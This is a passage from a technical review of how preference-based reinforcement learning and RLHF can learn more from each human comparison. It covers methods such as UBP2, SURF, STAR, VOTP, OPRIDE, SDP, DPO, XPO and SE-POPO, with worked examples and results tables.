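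UBP2, the planning method of Nabail and colleagues, uses uncertainty to choose the robot's actions. It simulates different sequences of actions and scores each one by its predicted reward, plus bonuses for uncertainty about the reward, the robot's surroundings and the value of the final position. The robot takes the first action of the highest-scoring sequence, then plans again. UBP2 also gives priority to questions about clips whose predicted rewards are high and uncertain.

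Across ten Meta-World tasks with a simulated judge, UBP2's average success was 76.1%, compared with 60.8% for RUNE. These figures average over the whole of training, so they give credit for learning early as well as for finishing well. Nabail and colleagues then removed one part at a time:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Complete UBP2 | 76.1% |
| No bonus for uncertain rewards | 75.5% |
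| No bonus for uncertain final values | 74.3% |
| No bonus for uncertain effects of actions | 69.8% |
| No preference for promising, uncertain questions | 69.3% |
| None of these | 62.6% |

Removing UBP2's bonus for uncertain rewards, the part most like RUNE, made almost no difference on average. The bonus for learning how the surroundings respond to the robot's actions mattered more, possibly because a robot can't show the judge an open drawer until it has learned to move one. The version with none of these parts scored only slightly higher than RUNE, so planning alone doesn't explain UBP2's lead.

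### How far do the two cases conflict?

The best evidence against variety is that QPA performed worse when 20% or 50% of its questions came from the whole replay buffer. But that buffer contains the same learner's earlier behaviour, which was usually worse. PB² gets its variety from policies that are all trained to do well under the latest reward model. It builds on QPA's code and still asks about recent clips, so questions can be both current and varied.

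Old clips can help if the learner once did something good and then abandoned it. Suppose a maze learner took a good corridor in 50 of its first 1,000 trips and in none of the next 9,000. If each question compares two trips drawn at random from all 10,000, about one question in 100 will compare the good corridor with something else, whereas none will if both trips come from the last 9,000. Old clips are a hindrance for a walker that only twitched early on, because they contain no good behaviour to rediscover and each question about them leaves one fewer for the walker's current gait.

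Differences between the tasks may therefore explain much of the disagreement. A walker can often improve its gait a little at a time, and its recent clips will include some strides that are slightly better than others. QPA did well on such tasks, and with a perfect judge PB² had no clear advantage there. In a maze, the learner may have to leave a corridor that looks good and go through places with lower predicted rewards before it finds the best path. Small variations on its current route won't show the judge why the learner should turn back.

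Driss and colleagues' tests suggest that recency isn't always essential when there are several policies. When they stopped restricting PB²'s questions to recent clips but still let the explorers copy the anchor, scores remained competitive in some tasks. The complete method did best overall, so they had no reason to drop the restriction, but the result suggests that asking about old clips isn't always a waste of the judge's time.

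A more direct comparison would repeat Hu and colleagues' test with three learners. The first learner's questions would cover only recent clips from its main policy. The second would draw 20% of its questions from the old replay buffer, as before, and the third would use that 20% to compare the main policy with new explorers. All three would need the same number of training steps, the same way of learning from each answer and the same judge. Starting them from a stuck policy would show whether the explorers can help it improve again. The test could also start from a steadily improving walker, to measure how much the explorer questions slow progress when they aren't needed.

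## How can each answer be made to teach more?

A simulated robot arm opened a safe in 37% of attempts when its policy was trained with ten answers from a scripted teacher. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) raised this to 84% by using a video model to extend the same ten answers to thousands of other pairs of clips. Other methods get extra information from examples of bad behaviour, a designer's existing reward formula, or the judge's reasons. Most of these methods help the reward model fit behaviour the learner already has, and few show the judge the new behaviour that a learner in a local optimum of the loop needs.

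### Cropping and pseudo-labels

SURF, the version of PEBBLE that Hu and colleagues compared with QPA, gets more training data from each answer by *cropping* the clips. Suppose a judge prefers a 64-step clip of a walker striding to one of a walker staggering. SURF cuts a 42-step piece out of each clip and trains the reward model as if the judge had preferred the striding piece. Each clip has 23 possible starting points, so one answer can produce 529 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily and contain no new judgement, but they make it harder for the reward model to memorise particular clips.

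Cropping can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. If the judge rejected a clip because the walker fell on the last step, only one of its 23 pieces shows the fall. The other 22 train the reward model to score the steps before the fall as bad.

SURF also uses *pseudo-labels*, answers that the program generates for pairs nobody has judged. If the reward model gives two clips totals of 6 and 1, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 99.3% chance that the judge will prefer the first. If the threshold is 99%, the program records that preference as an answer and trains on it, which makes the reward model even more confident.

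Pseudo-labelling is risky when the reward model is wrong. Suppose the model scores route B at 3 and the much better route C at −2. The gap is again 5, so the program records that the judge prefers B. At this gap, about 150 pseudo-labels cancel one real answer in favour of C, and a few stored trips along each route can supply hundreds of them.

Luu and colleagues trained policies on fixed sets of recordings with ten answers each. On one set of recordings of a one-legged hopper, with answers from people, the average score was 36.5 without pseudo-labels and 9.3 with SURF. They think this was probably because the reward model confirmed its own mistakes. On another hopper set, with scripted answers, SURF lowered the score from 89 to 66. But it raised the success rate at opening the safe from 37% to 74%, and in Hu and colleagues' experiments it clearly beat PEBBLE on the walker. Pseudo-labels seem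 to help when the first few answers have already made the reward model roughly accurate. They can't reveal that an unfamiliar behaviour is better, because they contain only what the reward model already predicts.

### Limiting overconfidence

With few answers, a network can keep lowering its loss by widening the gaps on its training pairs, without learning anything that applies to new ones. Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR* (2025), prevent this by treating every answer as slightly uncertain. If $\varepsilon$ is the chance they allow for a wrong answer, the loss on a pair is lowest when the gap is

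$$\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

The best gap is 4.6 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and 2.2 when it is 0.1. This technique is called label smoothing. It didn't help Lee and colleagues when the teacher made mistakes, but Bai and colleagues use it to stop the model from overfitting to a small number of correct answers.

STAR also makes the policy more cautious. The network that estimates future returns is usually applied to actions the robot has never tried in a given state, and it may overestimate the returns of some of them. STAR trains a second estimate using only actions from the replay buffer and penalises the policy for departing from the actions that this estimate rates highly. On Cheetah-run, SURF overestimated returns by 32% and STAR by 7%.

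Bai and colleagues removed each part in turn, using a scripted teacher:

| Version | Cheetah-run, 100 answers | Window Open, 100 answers | Sweep Into, 4,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete STAR | 714 | 65% | 81% |
| No limit on reward gaps | 609 | 50% | 60% |
| No limit on the policy | 580 | 41% | 51% |
| Neither | 492 | 10% | 42% |

Across six tasks, STAR reached 94% of the score of ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, compared with 53% for PEBBLE. The evidence from human answers is weaker. Four simulated robots each learned a new movement, such as a backflip, from 50 human answers, but Bai and colleagues judged the movements from videos. They also tested STAR on fixed recordings with human answers and report a 29.7% improvement over earlier methods. However, their averages in these tests show a lead of only 3% to 5% over DTR, a strong recent method, and another method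 did better than STAR on one of the three groups of tasks.

Limiting the gaps between scores could help a stuck learner. In the route example, the gap between A and B was 4. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the gap would settle at 2.2, and if the scores stayed centred on zero, the robot would take C 1.2% of the time. About one question in 42 would then be useful, instead of one in 1,490. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the limit is above 4, so it wouldn't help. STAR's other part works against exploration, because it keeps the policy close to actions it has already tried.

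### Extending answers to similar videos

Luu and colleagues' method, VOTP, also makes up answers for unjudged pairs, but it uses a network trained on videos of everyday human activities instead of the reward model. The network turns each clip into a list of numbers, and clips of similar movements get similar lists. VOTP then matches judged clips to unjudged ones by *optimal transport*, which finds the way to move one set of weights onto another with the least total distance.

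Suppose the judge preferred a clip of striding to a clip of falling, and the program needs a label for two new clips, X and Y. Each of the four clips has a weight of one half. The cheapest plan might send 0.4 of the striding clip's weight to X and 0.1 to Y, and do the opposite for the falling clip. The score for preferring X is then

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.4 - 0.1 \times 0.1}{0.25} = 0.6.$$

A score of 1 means a perfect match, and −1 means a perfect match with the order reversed. If the weights were 0.3 and 0.2 instead, the score would be only 0.2. In the robot-arm tasks, the program discarded labels that scored below a cutoff, which ranged from 0.35 to 0.45. With ten answers, the program combines the matches to all ten judged pairs.

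The table gives average results over five runs with ten answers. Scripted teachers gave the answers for the arm tasks, and people gave them for the hopper. The second column gives the results when Luu and colleagues set every reward to zero.

| Recordings | All rewards zero | Ten answers alone | SURF | VOTP | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a safe | 60% | 37% | 74% | 84% | 79% |
| Open a drawer | 61% | 36% | 58% | 71% | 83% |
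| Slide a plate | 38% | 15% | 23% | 58% | 56% |
| Sweep into a hole | 47% | 36% | 41% | 58% | 66% |
| Hopper, mixed quality | 28 | 37 | 9 | 91 | 88 |

Policies trained with a reward of zero everywhere did fairly well because the training algorithm favours recorded actions, and some of the recordings were good. On all four arm tasks, they did better than policies trained with a reward model fitted to ten answers alone. The zero reward is therefore the better baseline for measuring what VOTP's labels added. On the safe task, VOTP scored 24 points higher than the zero reward and 47 points higher than the ten-answer model.

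VOTP still saved many comparisons. Without extra labels, the learner needed roughly 50 to 100 answers on the locomotion tasks and about 1,000 on the arm tasks to match a policy trained on the true reward. With VOTP, ten answers were enough on the safe and plate tasks and on this hopper set.

Luu and colleagues also compared human and scripted answers on seven sets of recordings. The average score was 75.5 with human answers and 78.6 with scripted ones. Most of the difference came from two sets of walker recordings. On one of them, VOTP scored 91 with human answers and 108 with scripted ones, while a reward of zero scored 101. For the arm tasks, answers from four people who don't work in robotics did about as well as scripted ones.

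In a test on a real robot arm, a policy trained on five human answers lifted a banana in eight out of ten attempts, compared with five out of ten without the extra labels. With ten answers, the arm opened a drawer in seven out of ten attempts, compared with five without the extra labels. These differences could easily be due to chance, but the results show that the method can work outside a simulator.

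VOTP needs video of every clip, and it can't account for anything the video doesn't show, such as how hard a gripper squeezes. It also doesn't give the learner new behaviour. If the judged clips show only crawling and falling, the program has to match a clip of walking to one or the other.

### Choosing questions within a fixed dataset

Recordings can include good behaviour that the judge hasn't seen yet. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, look for questions about it by training two reward models and estimating how much future reward each one predicts from the behaviour in a clip. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are those estimates, the program chooses the pair of clips $\tau_1, \tau_2$ with the largest value of

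$$\big|\,(V_1(\tau_1)-V_2(\tau_1))-(V_1(\tau_2)-V_2(\tau_2))\,\big|.$$

Suppose one model scores two clips at 8 and 5, and the other scores them at 4 and 6. The first model rates the first clip 3 higher than the second clip, and the other model rates it 2 lower, so the result is 5. If the other model's scores were 4 and 1, the result would be zero, because both models would rate the first clip 3 higher.

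This rule should avoid wasting questions on comparisons between two kinds of fall. Estimates of future reward are calculated as if the robot will act well from then on, so they give little weight to rewards that a good policy would never collect.

OPRIDE also makes the policy less dependent on uncertain estimates. For the 30% of steps where the estimates vary most, it lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7. After ten such steps, a reward counts for 3% of its value instead of 90%.

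Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing questions on simulated arms. Every test used ten scripted answers and the same discount rule. The scores are percentages of a reference return.

| Task | Random questions | Disagreement about reward | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 14 | 10 | 79 |
| Sweep | 29 | 18 | 79 |
| Close a tap | 59 | 49 | 73 |
| Press a button | 77 | 67 | 78 |
| Reach a point | 83 | 87 | 88 |

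OPRIDE made a large difference on the first two tasks and almost none on the last two. On Sweep, a policy trained with zero reward also scored 29, so ten random questions seem to have taught the learner nothing useful. This may be because only 50 of the dataset's 1,000 attempts came from a program written for the task, with noise added, and most of the actions in the other 950 were random. If each question compared two attempts chosen at random, there would be a 37% chance that none of the ten compared one of the 50 with one of the 950.

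Ten answers weren't always enough for OPRIDE. On a task that involved using a hammer, it scored 50 after ten answers, 76 after 20 and 80 after 100. On a task that involved pushing an object, it scored 59 after ten answers in one experiment and 51 in another, while a policy trained with zero reward scored 58.

Yang and colleagues also recruited 15 people with gaming experience, who each answered 50 questions on each of five Atari games. OPRIDE did better than four other methods on every game, scoring 257 in Breakout against 154 for the next best. The researchers didn't repeat the test with scripted answers, so we can't tell how much human error affected the result. If the program pooled all the answers, each game took 750 comparisons, far more than the ten in the arm experiments.

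OPRIDE can help a learner that overlooks good behaviour in its recordings, but its questions can only cover behaviour that was recorded. In Yang and colleagues' theorem, one part of the error shrinks as the number of answers grows, and another shrinks as the dataset grows. The second part also increases with the largest ratio, across states, between how often the best policy visits a state and how often that state appears in the dataset. If the best policy spends 20% of its time in a doorway that appears in 0.1% of the recordings, that ratio is 200. If the doorway never appears, the theorem gives no guarantee, however many questions the judge answers.

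### Bad behaviour and other tasks

An untrained robot produces plenty of obviously bad behaviour, which a program can label without asking anyone. Muslimani and Taylor (2025) call their version of this method SDP in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Before the first question, a random policy takes 50,000 steps, and the program gives every step the lowest possible reward. The program then trains the reward model to predict these rewards and puts the steps in the replay buffer. Next, the policy practises for a while so that the judge's first questions show something other than the random movements.

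SDP was added to four methods, including PEBBLE and SURF, and each was tested on nine tasks with scripted teachers. SDP significantly improved final performance or learning speed in 23 of the 36 experiments, and significantly worsened neither in any of them. If SDP had no effect, chance should produce about two significant improvements.

In a study with 16 people, SDP also did significantly better than PEBBLE on two balancing tasks, with 40 and 48 comparisons. On the task of balancing a pole on a cart, it did about as well with people's answers as with scripted ones. Each session took 60 to 90 minutes. If a session covered both methods, as the design suggests, it took 38 to 68 seconds per answer, compared with the 3 to 5 seconds that Christiano and colleagues measured. Most of the extra time presumably went to instructions and waiting for the robot to train, so reducing the number of answers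 further might save people very little time.

In Muslimani and Taylor's survey of 45 preference-learning studies, fewer than half tested their methods on people other than the researchers, and only 41% of those included non-experts.

SDP can also use data from another task. When a walker was learning to walk, steps from a policy that had barely begun learning to stand helped about as much as random steps did. Data from another task also helped a four-legged robot and an arm about as much as random steps did. But the standing policy scored only 15% to 20% as high as a fully trained one. If it had stood well, SDP would have taught the walking robot that being upright earns no reward.

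Answers from earlier tasks can also help. A program can train a reward model on several tasks and then adjust it with a few new answers, although the earlier tasks also required human feedback. PEARL uses optimal transport to transfer preferences from one task to another, but Luu and colleagues point out that both tasks must have the same states and actions, and that the transferred preferences can be very uncertain.

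Giving bad behaviour a low score may push the learner towards something new, because unfamiliar behaviour then looks better by comparison. This fails if the network gives everything the same low score. A learned model of how the robot moves could widen the comparisons more directly, by simulating sequences of actions that the robot has never performed for the judge to compare. Nabail and colleagues' planning method already simulates such sequences to choose its actions. But a model trained only on crawling may be badly wrong about walking, and the judge could prefer a movement that the robot can't make.

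### Correcting a hand-written reward

Designers often have a rough idea of the reward before they ask any questions. Preference-based reward repair (PBRR) keeps their formula and uses comparisons to learn a *correction term*, a second function that the program adds to it:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r_{\text{hand}}(s,a) + g(s,a).$$

The correction $g$ starts at or near zero. Suppose the formula gives the walker 48 for a clip of hopping on one leg and 45 for a clip of walking on two. It predicts that the judge will prefer hopping 95% of the time. If the judge prefers walking, a correction of −0.1 for each of the 50 hopping steps lowers the hopping total to 43, and the predicted chance that the judge prefers walking rises to 88%. The rest of the formula stays the same, so the judge doesn't have to teach the reward model that falling over is bad.

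The program can target likely mistakes by training a policy on the current reward function and asking the judge to compare the policy's behaviour with behaviour the designer already knows is acceptable. If the judge prefers the new behaviour, that part of the reward function is probably fine. If not, the comparison has revealed a fault, and the program can correct it and train again. This works better than comparing random clips because a policy trained to get the highest score tends to end up in exactly the situations where the reward function gives too high a score.

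The number of comparisons this saves depends on how much of the formula is right. If the formula narrows 1,024 possible reward functions to 32, five perfect answers instead of ten can identify the right one. But if the right function isn't among the 32, the program has to correct the designer's mistake first.

A hand-written reward can also prevent a local optimum of the loop by giving the best behaviour, such as C in the route example, a high starting score, or make it worse by giving that behaviour a low one. The targeted questions are good at finding behaviour that the hand-written reward overrates, but they may never show behaviour that it underrates.

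### Rankings and reasons

Judges can also give more information in each answer. The table shows the most information each kind of answer can convey if every possible answer is equally likely and the judge makes no mistakes.

| Answer | Bits per question | Bits per clip watched | Pairs it puts in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two clips | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Best of four | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Ranking of four | 4.6 | 1.1 | 6 |
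| Best of eight | 3 | 0.4 | 7 |
| Ranking of eight | 15.3 | 1.9 | 28 |

Picking the best of four clips gives twice as much information per question as an ordinary comparison, but no more per clip, so it saves no time if the judge spends most of it watching. Ranking all four gives more than twice as much per clip, but the judge also has to remember and order them. A fair test would time people doing both.

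A program can also build a ranking out of ordinary comparisons. The person compares each new clip with the middle clip in the list, then with the middle clip of the half where it belongs, and so on until its place is found. Ranking ten clips this way takes at most 25 answers and gives the order of all 45 pairs. In Luu and colleagues' tests with ten scripted answers, LiRE, a method that learns from ranked lists, opened the safe in 84% of attempts, compared with 37% for separate comparisons, and the drawer in 70%, compared with 36%.

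But one wrong answer can put several pairs in the wrong order. If the best of ten clips is added to the list last and the judge wrongly prefers the middle clip to it, the best clip ends up below five worse ones, even if every later answer is correct.

Ratings avoid the need to compare clips. On some locomotion tasks, a learner using SDP and 60 scripted ratings matched the final performance of one trained on the true reward. But a script can rate clips by their exact total reward, which people can't.

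A reason can show why a judge prefers one option, which a comparison alone may leave unclear. If route B has more riverside path and fewer stairs than route A, a judge who prefers B might like rivers or dislike stairs. By adding "because of the river", the judge tells the program which feature to reward. Choosing from eight equally likely reasons can add as many as three bits to the comparison's one, so the judge can convey twice as much per minute even if each answer takes twice as long. Marking the moment when a walker stumbles could add even more, because it picks out one step in a clip of 50.

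Rankings and labels describe only the clips on the screen, but comparative language can also describe behavior the clips don't show. A judge might say that both A and B would be better if they avoided the dangerous crossing, which could lead the robot to try a third option, C. The program would still have to turn the sentence into a reward or a new policy, and it could misinterpret what the judge meant.

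### Letting machines compare the clips

A vision-language model, which can process both images and text, can replace the human judge. Given a description of the task and two clips, it picks the clip that fits the description better. Luu and colleagues write that this approach depends on carefully written prompts, and that rewards based on how well a video matches a text description are often noisy and inconsistent.

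The accuracy of machine labels can vary a lot between similar tasks. When Luu and colleagues checked the labels that VOTP had produced from ten scripted answers, 97% were correct for opening a drawer but only 67% for sweeping an object into a hole. If the mistakes were random, a drawer label would convey up to 0.83 bits and a sweeping label up to 0.09, so it would take about ten sweeping labels to match one drawer label. These figures may not apply to a vision-language model that judges clips from a description.

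A machine judge may also repeat its mistakes. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the majority of three answers is right about 90% of the time. But if a model misreads the same camera angle every time, asking it again doesn't help.

Machine judges save human labour, but they don't increase how much is learned from each answer. In the route example, a person would need around two hours on average to reach a useful question about C, while a machine could answer the questions unattended. But using a machine judge doesn't make the robot any more likely to take C, and the judge can't compare C with other routes if the robot never takes it.

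## Do language models trained on comparisons face the same limits?

A language model can miss a good answer for the same reason the delivery robot missed route C. If the model almost never writes that answer, the judge rarely gets the chance to prefer it. This risk is usually smaller than for an untrained walker, because the model can write sensible answers before it is trained on comparisons. The largest reported savings in comparisons come from language models, although the judge in most of these experiments is another model rather than a person.

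### What differs from control tasks

RLHF usually starts with a language model that has already been trained on a huge amount of text and then on answers that people wrote. People therefore compare coherent answers from the start, whereas the first clips they compare of a simulated walker show it only twitching.

The task also has a simpler structure. The model writes an answer to a prompt, and the judge compares two whole answers to the same prompt, so we can treat each answer as a single decision. The model doesn't have to learn how its actions affect the world, as a robot must before it can open a drawer. But the number of possible answers is vast. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about $10^{47}$ different texts that are ten pieces long.

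Researchers often collect all the comparisons in one batch before training, an approach called *offline* RLHF. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) argues that this wastes expensive feedback, because researchers can't use what the model has learned to choose later comparisons. *Online* RLHF collects new comparisons during training, as the walker's training loop did.

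Training also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

averaged over prompts. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has an exact formula:

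$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

It multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses this formula to avoid training a separate reward model. Rearranging it gives the difference in reward between two answers as

$$r(x,y)-r(x,y') = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}.$$

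DPO puts the policy's probabilities into the right-hand side and fits them to the judge's choices with the usual cross-entropy loss, so one network serves as both policy and reward model.

### A good answer that the model almost never writes

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, an ordinary one with a reward of 0 and an excellent one with a reward of 1. For each comparison, the learner samples two answers from the starting model. The comparison is useful only if one is ordinary and the other is excellent.

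| Starting chance of the excellent answer | $\beta$ | Its chance under the best policy | Average wait for a useful comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 99.96% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 96% | 500 |
| One in a million | 0.1 | 2% | 500,000 |
| One in a million | 0.05 | 99.8% | 500,000 |

The last two rows show how the penalty affects the trap. Switching entirely to an answer with starting probability $p$ incurs a penalty of $\beta\ln(1/p)$. If the excellent answer has a starting probability of one in a million, the penalty is 1.38 when $\beta$ is 0.1, which is more than the answer's reward. A learner that never finds the answer loses almost nothing on the penalised objective, although a person would still prefer that answer. When $\beta$ is 0.05, the penalty is 0.69, so the best policy nearly always gives the excellent answer. But the learner still needs half a million comparisons on average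 before that answer appears beside the ordinary one.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this way of collecting answers *passive exploration*. The learner samples both answers from its current model and relies on chance for variety. They proved that online DPO can fail even on a problem with one decision and two possible answers. For some starting models, there is a fixed chance that every policy stays at least 1/8 below the best penalised score for as many as

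$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

comparisons. This is only 6 comparisons when $\beta$ is 0.05, but it is 259 at 0.02 and about 134,000 at 0.01. The same argument covers DPO on a fixed dataset, so collecting fresh answers doesn't remove the problem by itself.

A real model's choice is rarely this stark, because it can generalise from features that answers share, as the robot could with riverside paths. The two-answer example applies best when the excellent answer depends on something absent from the common answers, such as an unusual step in a proof.

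### Optimism in 2024

Xie and colleagues proposed a method called XPO that changes one line of online DPO. In each round, the learner samples one answer from the current model and another from the starting model, and the judge compares them. The learner then minimises the DPO loss plus

$$\alpha\sum_i \log \pi(\tilde y_i),$$

where the $\tilde y_i$ are the answers that came from the starting model and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Minimising this term makes the starting model's usual answers less likely, which leaves more probability for unfamiliar ones. In the two-answer example, it would shift probability towards the excellent answer before the judge had ever seen it.

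With a real vocabulary, some of that probability can go to nonsense. The learner can identify the nonsense only from the judge's rejections, so exploration uses comparisons too. Xie and colleagues proved that XPO finds a nearly optimal policy even if the starting model rarely gives the best answers, provided the space of policies isn't too hard to explore. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched versions of DPO without its exploration bonus while using significantly less preference data. Two other groups proposed similar bonuses at about the same time.

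These guarantees had a serious weakness, because the number of comparisons they required grew exponentially with the range of possible rewards. Xie and colleagues left open whether any practical method could avoid this growth.

### When the better answer always wins

In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) concluded that language models trained on comparisons do face the same limits. They traced the exponential growth in the feedback needed to how the second answer in each comparison is chosen. If that answer is always weak, the current model's answer and the best possible one both beat it almost every time, just as a limp and a smooth stride both beat lying down. The results then give little information about which of the two is better.

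This qualifies an earlier remedy. Comparing everything with a fixed reference keeps the learner from comparing route B with itself, but a reference that is far worse than the current policy soon stops being informative. Chen and colleagues' method, SE-POPO, therefore keeps raising the standard:

1. Use the starting model as the opponent that supplies the second answer.
2. Run many rounds in which the current model supplies the first answer. Update the policy with the DPO loss plus a bonus for a high predicted chance of beating the opponent.
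3. Make the resulting policy the new opponent.
4. Repeat, with about as many opponents as there are units in the reward range $R_{\max}$.

The bonus favours policies that might win more often, while XPO's bonus favours policies that might earn more reward. The difference matters when the reward gap is large, because a win rate can't go above 100%.

A weak opponent is still useful at first. If the best answer beats it almost every time, a policy with nearly the same win rate must also be clearly better than the opponent. That policy then becomes a stronger opponent. Once the policy's answer is at most one unit of reward better than the opponent's, its shortfall from the best reward is at most $20R_{\max}$ times its shortfall in win rate, without the exponential factor.

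Chen and colleagues prove that SE-POPO comes within $\epsilon$ of the best reward with a number of comparisons on the order of

$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^7\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of features that determine the win probabilities, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. The main proof assumes that win probabilities are linear in those features and that the penalty is very weak. A seventh power isn't small, since a reward range of 10 gives a factor of ten million. But the corresponding factor for XPO is about $2\times10^{19}$, if we use the version of its bound in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025).

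The experiments show a much smaller difference. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 for three iterations, with another model of the same size as the judge. They used a simplified bonus because the full one was too slow to compute. They compared their method with two baselines, XPO and iterative DPO, which explores passively in large batches.

| Test after three iterations | Iterative DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
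|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on new prompts of the same kind | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval prompts, same judge | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, different judge, adjusted for length | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% |
| Average answer length on AlpacaEval 2.0 | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

Chen and colleagues describe the lead as large, but it is about one point in the tests that use the training judge. They argue that these tests matter most because the judge rarely changes between training and testing in practice. The lead is larger in tests with a different judge, although they don't report how much results vary between runs. The bonuses in XPO and SE-POPO also encourage longer answers.

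A separate experiment with iterative DPO tested the choice of opponent. When both answers came from the latest model, the win rate against the starting model rose from 87.0% after two iterations to 91.2% after three. When one answer always came from the starting model, it rose from 86.8% to 89.4%. These win rates fit the theory, but the average reward reported beside them after three iterations was higher when one answer came from the starting model. Two of the reward entries may have been swapped, since the main results give iterative DPO the higher figure.

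### When fresh answers are enough

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about passive exploration. It proves that online DPO can improve its own coverage without an exploration bonus. The first batch of comparisons moves the policy closer to the best policy. The new policy's answers then vary more in the ways that matter, so the next batch is more informative.

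They measure this with a coverage coefficient $\mathcal C$. A coefficient of 10,000 means, roughly, that the best policy's answers vary 10,000 times as much in some feature as the starting model's answers do. Let $R$ bound how strongly the best policy reweights the features of the starting model's answers, and let $\epsilon$ be the allowed error in those weights. Apart from constants, the number of features and most logarithmic factors, the numbers of comparisons are

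$$\text{offline, in the worst case: } \frac{\mathcal C}{\epsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{online: } \max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\epsilon^2},\; \mathcal C\ln\frac{R}{\epsilon}\right).$$

With $\mathcal C = 10{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the offline figure is a million and the online figure is about 39,000. Poor coverage increases the data that offline learning needs for every gain in precision, whereas it increases the data that online learning needs mainly at the start.

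The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The judge follows the Bradley–Terry model.
- The policy depends on known features through a weighted sum, and the best policy has this form.
- The best policy's answers vary in every relevant feature.
- Coverage improves steadily as the policy approaches the best one.
- Rewards are bounded, and each update finds the exact minimum of the DPO loss.
- Every batch is larger than a threshold proportional to $\mathcal C$.

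The last assumption explains why the theorem doesn't contradict the trap. Xie and colleagues' example fails because the learner gets too few comparisons for the good answer to show up. Kim and colleagues assume a first batch large enough to learn about that answer, and they agree that this requirement is unavoidable when all the answers come from the starting model. In the route example, a batch of 140 questions has only a 9% chance of including a useful one about route C. A batch of 10,000 would include about seven, with a 0.1% chance of including none.

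Shared features also make the trap less likely. If a language model's ordinary answers already differ in clarity, accuracy and tone, $\mathcal C$ could be moderate even when the best answer is extremely rare. In the worst case, though, $\mathcal C$ grows exponentially with $R$.

Kim and colleagues also designed a method that depends less on the starting model. Half of the comparisons come from the current policy, and half come from a fixed distribution that covers all the features as evenly as possible. Two rounds are then enough, and the total number of comparisons grows as $dR^2/\epsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of features. So deliberate variety can still help a learner whose new answers are already improving. But the method requires knowing the features and computing the distribution for every prompt, and their experiments on summaries and chat don't test it.

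In the summary experiment, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters learned to summarise Reddit posts. A reward model with 6.9 billion parameters judged the answers, and the final win rates came from gpt-5-mini's judgements. Averaged over five runs, online DPO kept improving over five iterations, while offline DPO levelled off and then got worse after its first pass through the data. However, online DPO received new labels in every iteration, while offline DPO reused the first batch five times. The experiment shows that fresh labelled answers help, but not that the model learned more from each label.

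The chat experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. Offline DPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three passes through its data. Online DPO reached 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after its first, second and third iterations. It overtook offline DPO in the second iteration on this measure, but only in the third on the unadjusted win rate.

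When the judge is a reward model, its scores also show how much better one answer is than the other, which an ordinary comparison does not. Kim and colleagues trained policies to match these score differences directly. In theory, the error then falls in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, until the reward model's mistakes become the limit. In the chat test, their method did about as well as online DPO, with an adjusted score of 44.0% against 45.4%.

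### Borrowing answers from other models

A learner can also get better coverage by letting another model write some of the answers. Huang and colleagues study this when several imperfect reward models are available and nobody knows which one best matches the judge. Each reward model supplies answers that it scores highly, and the judge compares them, so the learner doesn't have to rely on the reward model's scores.

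They show that the penalty makes a policy's score a guide to its coverage. Without a penalty, a policy that always gives the second-best answer can score almost as well as the best policy and still never show the best answer. A penalty discourages policies that always give one answer. If rewards range from 0 to $R$, coverage of the best policy $\pi^*$ by another policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\pi^*\mid\pi) \le 1+\kappa\big(e^{2R/\beta}\big)\,\frac{J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\pi)}{\beta}, \qquad \kappa(z)=\frac{(z-1)^2}{z-1-\ln z}.$$

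A coverage value of 1 is perfect, and higher values are worse. With $R=1$ and $\beta=1$, a policy that scores 0.1 below the best has a coverage value of at most 1.9. With $\beta=0.1$, that upper bound rises to almost 500 million. Typical settings for $\beta$ are between 0.01 and 0.1, so the guarantee is weak in practice.

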